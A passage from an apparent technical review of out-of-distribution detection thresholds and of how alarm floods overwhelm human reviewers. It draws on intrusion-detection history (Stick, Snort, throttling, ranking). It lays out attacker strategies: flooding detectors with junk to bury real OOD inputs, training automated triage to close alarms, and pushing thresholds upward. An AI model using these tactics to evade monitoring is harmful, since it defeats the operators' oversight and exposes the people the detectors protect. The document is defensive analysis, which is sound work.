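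Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs in which the old threshold gave a false alarm rate of at least 12% and OOD inputs made up no more than 10% of the stream. CDC brought the false alarm rate below the 10% target in every run, to an average of 4.2%. Because it set the threshold more cautiously than the target required, CDC caught a median of only 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with correct labels, and 63% in the repeat experiment.

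The method also limits the total number of alarms, which an attacker could exploit. Suppose an attacker plants inputs with extreme scores until they make up about 9% of the traffic. With an accurate estimate of c, the detector flags about the top 9% of all inputs, and nearly all of those are the planted ones. False alarms on ordinary inputs almost disappear, and less extreme OOD inputs pass. The operator still gets alarms on about 9% of the traffic, close to the usual 10%. This follows from the arithmetic, but Balachandran did not test it.

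### Why unlabelled data are not enough

No method that relies on unlabelled scores can fully solve this problem, because harmless drift and planted OOD inputs can produce exactly the same scores. Balachandran proved this by comparing two situations. In both, the old threshold originally flagged 10% of ordinary inputs, and 1,000 new inputs arrive:

- **Planted inputs:** 950 inputs are ordinary and have not changed. The other 50 are OOD, and their scores follow the same distribution as the top 10% of ordinary scores.
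- **Harmless drift:** all 1,000 inputs are ordinary, but high scores have become more common. The overall distribution of scores is the same as with the planted inputs.

With planted inputs, 145 inputs lie above the old threshold, of which 95 are ordinary and 50 are OOD. With harmless drift, 145 inputs also lie above it, but all are ordinary. A method without labels has the same information in both situations, so it must choose its threshold in the same way.

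To keep the false alarm rate at 10% under harmless drift, the method can flag only 100 of the 1,000 inputs, so it has to raise the threshold until only 100 of the 145 above the old threshold are still flagged. Among those 145, the planted and ordinary inputs have the same distribution of scores, so the new threshold catches 69% (100/145) of the planted inputs. An operator with labels could have kept the old threshold and caught all 50.

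For a target rate α and an OOD share π, the highest detection rate that such a method can achieve in this worst case is

α / (π + α(1 − π))

With a 10% target, the ceiling is 92% when 1% of inputs are OOD, 69% when 5% are, and 53% when 10% are. With a 5% target, the ceiling is 51% when 5% of inputs are OOD.

The 69% ceiling applies to OOD inputs that imitate the highest-scoring ordinary ones, and a detector can exceed it on inputs that stand out more. When 5% of inputs were OOD, CDC's median detection was 75% of what correct labels would have allowed. The overall figure of 67% combines several OOD shares and easier OOD inputs, so its closeness to the ceiling does not show that CDC is nearly as good as possible.

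An attacker who can imitate high-scoring ordinary inputs can make an attack hard to distinguish from drift. If the operator treats a change in scores as drift, more OOD inputs get through, but treating it as an attack causes more false alarms if it was actually drift.

### Recalibrating on verified inputs

If people confirm which recent inputs are ID, the engineer can set a new threshold using only those, as Yun and colleagues did for altered images. They recommend collecting new calibration data whenever the classifier, the preprocessing or the kind of input changes. If the score depends on statistics from ordinary inputs, the engineer needs one set of verified inputs to update the score and a separate set to choose the threshold.

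This takes little work if the inputs are easy to check. If 5% of the traffic is OOD, people would need to check about 1,050 inputs to find 1,000 ID ones, which is enough for most purposes. They would need to repeat the work each time the inputs change.

The recalibration sample has to include inputs that raised alarms. Using only unflagged inputs, and assuming they are all ordinary, saves effort but removes the highest-scoring 5% of ordinary inputs. This nearly doubles the false alarm rate, just as deleting the top scores from a clean calibration set does. A second recalibration would raise the rate to 14.3%, and a tenth to 43%, even if ordinary inputs never changed and nobody attacked the system.

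Attackers can also manipulate verified samples. A perturbed image may look ordinary to the person checking it but have a high score, so it can raise the threshold as planted calibration examples do. If the operator draws the sample at random from current traffic, the attacker's share of the sample will roughly match their share of the traffic. The attacker can try again at every recalibration.

### Thresholds set by human feedback

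*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* uses labels to control missed detections (the "false positives" in its title) instead. The method aims to keep the missed detection rate at or below 5% with as little human work as possible:

1. At first, people review every input.
2. Once the method has a usable threshold, they review every flagged input and a random sample of the others, 20% in the experiments.
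3. The method uses the confirmed OOD inputs to estimate the missed detection rate at each possible threshold. Each OOD input found in the 20% sample counts five times, to make up for those that nobody checked.
4. It chooses the highest threshold at which this estimate plus a safety margin is no more than 5%.

The method learns only from OOD inputs, so it takes longer to find its first usable threshold when they are rare. In simulations, this took about 1,770 inputs when 20% were OOD and about 14,200 when 2.5% were. The guarantee on missed detections applies only while the distributions stay the same.

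The best threshold for this purpose depends only on the scores of OOD inputs. If ordinary inputs start to score higher, the threshold doesn't change, and the detector flags more of them. An attacker can therefore raise the false alarm rate by sending ordinary inputs from frequently flagged classes, just as they could with a fixed threshold.

OOD inputs can also affect the false alarm rate under this method, which they cannot do when the threshold is fixed. In one simulation, OOD scores move closer to ordinary ones by a quarter of a standard deviation. The detector then has to lower its threshold to keep missing only 5% of OOD inputs. The simulated distributions imply that this raises its false alarm rate from 10.9% to 16.4%. An attacker who submits OOD inputs that closely resemble ordinary ones could cause more false alarms for every user, provided the reviewers recognise those inputs as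 OOD. The paper did not test such an attack.

The method can adapt to new kinds of OOD input by using only the most recent confirmed examples. With a short window, it responds to changes sooner but has fewer examples, so it needs a wider safety margin and flags more ordinary inputs. One version restarts whenever the estimated missed detection rate is clearly above 5%. It discards its examples and sends every input to people until it has enough new ones, so the false alarm rate is temporarily 100%. An attacker who kept changing the type of OOD input might be able to force repeated restarts. The simulated start-up time suggests that each restart would require about 14,000 reviews if 2.5% of inputs were OOD.

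Reviewers' labels would also let an operator estimate the false alarm rate, because reviewers check all flagged inputs and a known fraction of the rest. The operator could then notice a rise and look for its cause. But if ordinary and OOD scores have moved closer together, there may be no threshold that keeps both error rates at their targets.

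## What a flood of alarms does to the people who review them

An organisation can still miss an OOD input that its detector flags, because someone has to look at the alarm. When reviewers have time for only some alarms, each extra false alarm makes them less likely to reach a real one.

### From more false alarms to fewer real cases

Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are OOD. The detector flags 90 of those, and reviewers have time for 2,000 alarms, which they pick at random. If there are A false alarms, and the total exceeds 2,000, the expected number of OOD inputs they find is

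found = 2,000 × 90 / (A + 90)

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms reviewed | OOD inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | 1,900 | 100% | 90 |
| 5% | 49,995 | 4.0% | 3.6 |
| 8.8% | 87,991 | 2.3% | 2.0 |

The 8.8% is the false alarm rate of the most-flagged class for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. The detector misses 10% of OOD inputs in every row, but the system as a whole misses about 96% at a 5% false alarm rate and 98% at 8.8%. An attacker who can find inputs that always raise an alarm could cause the same drop from 3.6 to 2.0 by sending about 38,000 of them a day, less than 4% of the traffic.

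Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the underlying argument about computer networks. When very few events are intrusions, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. In Axelsson's example, a small network logs a million audit records a day, and two intrusions leave ten records each. If a detector caught all 20 records and wrongly flagged one ordinary record in 100,000, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real. The detector in the earlier example would need a false alarm rate of about 0.0045%, roughly 1,100 times lower than 5%, to reach the same proportion.

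Axelsson also expected operators to stop responding long before they ran out of time. One person could check 100 false alarms and two real ones in a day, but Axelsson thought that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off. Axelsson's evidence came from studies of power stations, factories and ships, because no one had yet run such experiments in computer security. If Axelsson was right, the table is too optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers examine every alarm they open with equal care.

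A later study, *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), compared people who reviewed simulated alarms of which either 50% or 86% were false. Both conditions are milder than the example with a 5% false alarm rate, where 99.8% of the alarms are false.

### How many alarms reviewers receive

Some of the best measurements come from security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from a nine-person centre at a US supercomputing facility, covering 2018 to 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were connected with successful attacks. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate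 explanation. Despite their volume, the network alerts missed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

Other figures are much lower. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, but notes that some reports give figures above 10,000. The figures probably differ partly because some sources count raw alerts and others count only the alerts left after automatic filtering. Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Fuse*, estimate from their own experience that a team of ten can handle about 300 alerts a day. At that pace, the 2,000 reviews in the example would take about 67 people.

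Average alarm rates also hide the busiest hours. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that the most serious failures come from sudden surges rather than the usual background rate. An attacker can choose when to cause a surge. But reviewers can miss important alarms even without one. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the data breach at the retailer Target, where security staff did not act on alerts their tools had raised.

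### Alert floods in network security

Attackers have had tools for flooding reviewers since at least 2001. Most intrusion detection systems then compared network traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Giovanni's *Fun with Packets* describes a program called Stick that exploited this. Stick read the public signatures of Snort, a free intrusion detection system, and generated matching packets with random sender addresses. It set off more than 450 alarms within two seconds and drove the sensor's processor to 100%. But Giovanni's main target was the staff, because organisations hire only enough people to handle a normal number of alarms.

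The FBI issued a warning about Stick in March 2001, before its release. Giovanni reported that month, in the mailing-list message *Re: Stick DOS*, that one commercial sensor had switched itself off during testing, and he promised to give vendors time to fix their products. Tedesco and Aickelin call the method an alert flood attack in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008). They write that the flood can fill the sensor's storage, exceed the rate at which it can report alerts, or bury a real attack among bogus ones.

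Snort's developers responded by ignoring packets that did not belong to an established connection. This made flooding harder, because an attacker then had to send at least three packets for each alarm and find a computer on the network that would answer. The change could not protect signatures for traffic that needs no connection.

Stick and a similar tool called Snot targeted signature rules, not OOD scores. An attacker could read the signatures to learn exactly what to send. OOD detectors have no such public list, but any sufficiently unusual input will set them off, and padding a web request with meaningless text was enough to trigger some of the filters described earlier. Reviewers' time is equally limited in both cases. Snort's remedy is harder to copy for OOD detectors, because an operator cannot dismiss an input as invalid just because it is unusual. Requiring an account or a payment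 would at least make the attacker spend some effort or money on each alarm.

### Occupying an operator's attention

Huang and Zhu (2021, *RADAMS*) modelled how a flood of alerts affects one operator in an industrial control room. They call the flood an informational denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker mixes real attacks with feints meant only to trigger alerts. For example, the attacker might repeatedly enter wrong passwords for a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor.

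The operator in the model inspects one alert at a time. The operator may leave an alert unfinished when a new one arrives, and works less efficiently once too many have arrived. Unfinished alerts go into a queue, where they may wait until it is too late to respond.

Huang and Zhu's software tries to protect the operator's attention by making the next m alerts less noticeable whenever an inspection begins, for example by muting their sound or showing them in a paler colour. It delays these alerts without deleting them. A learning algorithm chooses m based on each alert's source and apparent severity.

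In a simplified version of the model, the operator always switches to the next noticeable alert. Alerts arrive at random at an average rate of β per second, and an inspection takes d seconds. If the operator can always reach a verdict given enough time, the chance of finishing an inspection is

P(m) = e^(−βd) × [1 + βd + (βd)²/2! + … + (βd)^m/m!]

This is the probability that at most m alerts arrive during the inspection. The table applies the formula to 20-second inspections.

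| Average time between alerts | Inspections finished, m = 0 | Inspections finished, m = 3 | All alerts fully inspected, m = 0 | All alerts fully inspected, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 37% | 98% | 37% | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 14% | 86% | 14% | 21% |
| 5 seconds | 2% | 43% | 2% | 11% |

With m = 3, the operator inspects only one alert in four as it arrives. Muting therefore leads the operator to complete fewer inspections when alerts arrive slowly and more when they arrive quickly. An attacker who knew about the muting could send a feint, wait for the operator to start inspecting it, and launch the real attack while new alerts are muted.

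In Huang and Zhu's main simulations, the strategy lowered their measure of risk, which combines the cost of unfinished alerts with the value of correct decisions, by 16% to 20%. In another test, the attacker had a fixed budget and each feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack. The strategy brought no benefit there once feints exceeded 80% of the attacks. Someone flooding an OOD detector with harmless inputs could easily exceed that share, because such inputs cost almost nothing. Huang and Zhu chose the costs and inspection times themselves, partly from earlier literature, and tested no human operators.

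### Throttling and grouping

Throttling limits how many alarms reach reviewers in a given time. In *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013), Tedesco and Aickelin used a token bucket, which gains one token per second and holds at most ten. Each alert uses up a token, and the filter drops any alert that arrives when the bucket is empty. On a recorded flood, this cut the number of alerts from 300,299 to 109.

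The filter does not distinguish important alerts from unimportant ones, so an attacker can empty the bucket with a burst of junk and then immediately send the real attack. Tedesco and Aickelin warned that plain throttling could help attackers this way. Their strategic version gives a separate bucket to each step in an attack graph, a map of how one exploit can prepare for another. A flood of one kind of alert then cannot use up the tokens meant for another.

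That version cut 300,741 alerts to 696. However, the recording contained no multi-step attacks, as Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) acknowledge in *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation*, so the test could not show whether that version would keep the important alerts from a real multi-step attack. The operator of an OOD detector could similarly use one bucket per predicted class. An attacker who knew which class the classifier would assign to an OOD input could flood that class before submitting the input.

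Grouping replaces repeated alarms with a single entry and a count, so reviewers lose less information than with throttling. It works well when the alarms are identical, but Stick varied the sender addresses, so its alarms differed. Tedesco and Aickelin suggest grouping such alarms anyway and storing only the differences between them.

For an OOD detector, the software would have to group inputs that are similar but not identical. An attacker could then vary the junk so that it forms many small groups, or make it resemble the OOD input they want to hide. In the second case, a reviewer who opens a few harmless examples may dismiss the whole group, including the OOD input.

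### Ranking and random sampling

Reviewers can find far more OOD inputs by opening the highest-scoring alarms first than by sampling alarms at random, but ranking is much easier to attack. The next table combines the daily totals above with the earlier bell-curve example, in which ID scores centre on 0 and OOD scores on 3. In the last column, an attacker adds 2,000 junk inputs (about 0.2% of the traffic) with extreme scores.

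| How reviewers choose 2,000 alarms | OOD inputs found, ordinary day | OOD inputs found, with junk added |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Highest scores first | 55 | about 0 |
| 1,000 highest scores, 1,000 at random | 47 | 1.8 |

Reviewers can split their time between the top of a ranked list and a random sample of alarms, which keeps most of the benefit of ranking on an ordinary day. An attacker's false alarms fill the top of the list but only slightly dilute the random sample, so the attacker still cannot be sure that nobody will open a particular alarm.

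Random sampling is most useful against attackers who need many OOD inputs. If all 90 flagged inputs in the first example belong to one campaign, reviewers have a 97% chance of opening at least one at a 5% false alarm rate, and an 87% chance at 8.8%. If the attacker needs only one OOD input to get through, the chance that a reviewer opens its alarm is 4.0% at the lower false alarm rate and 2.3% at the higher one.

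Some ranking systems learn from reviewers. *CORTEX* describes one that closes harmless alarms automatically by imitating analysts' past actions. An attacker could send harmless inputs that resemble a planned OOD input until the system learned to close alarms of that kind. Giovanni described the same weakness in statistical profiling, which gives repeated anomalies a lower priority, so reviewers could miss a real attack.

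The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) notes that one method for choosing alerts when capacity is limited assumes a static threat, so it does not account for attackers who adapt. Wu and colleagues add that ranking alerts by statistical rarity can miss intruders who use legitimate system commands, because their activity looks ordinary.

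### Limits per source

An operator can cap the number of alarms that any one user or network address may add to the queue. With a cap of ten a day, the attacker who wanted to add 38,000 alarms would need 3,800 accounts. This is a serious obstacle if accounts cost money or require proof of identity, but a weak one if the system identifies users only by network address, because an attacker may be able to use many addresses or make them up, as Stick did.

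If the system discards further alarms from a source that has reached its cap but still accepts its inputs, an attacker can send ten unusual but harmless inputs and then the OOD one, which no reviewer will see. Blocking the source prevents this, but then someone who plants text or altered pictures in other people's requests could push those people over the cap and lock them out.

### Raising the threshold

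All these measures deal with alarms after the detector has raised them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) relays the criticism that machine learning tools of this kind are "end of pipe" solutions. Raising the threshold makes the detector raise fewer alarms, but Axelsson points out that it also lowers the detection rate.

In the bell-curve example, raising the threshold from 1.645 to about 2.89 would cut the daily alarms from roughly 50,000 to 2,000. Reviewers could then check every alarm and would find the same 55 OOD inputs as with ranking. This is a large improvement for reviewers who had been picking alarms at random. But the detector would now miss about 45% of OOD inputs instead of 8.8%. If the system automatically blocks whatever it flags, about 37 more OOD inputs would get through each day.

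An attacker can make the operator raise the threshold further by sending junk that scores about 4. The junk keeps setting off alarms until the threshold is above 4, where the detector misses at least 84% of OOD inputs. The attacker can then switch from junk to OOD inputs. Like the rule that halts updates when false alarms rise, raising the threshold is a response to the number of alarms, so it gives some control to whoever can create them.

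The operator could lower the threshold again after the flood, but people often leave such changes in place. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of security detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising alarms in a particular circumstance. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and they lasted about as long when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack.

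Many of these exclusions also give attackers a way in. Of those based on a file's location or name, 64.1% would apply to any program that a user without special privileges gave the right filename. These exclusions are changes to written rules in a shared collection, so thresholds in working OOD detectors may not follow the same pattern. But a raised threshold has the same weakness if nobody records why it changed or when to review it, because it could let OOD inputs through for years after a flood that may have lasted only an hour.
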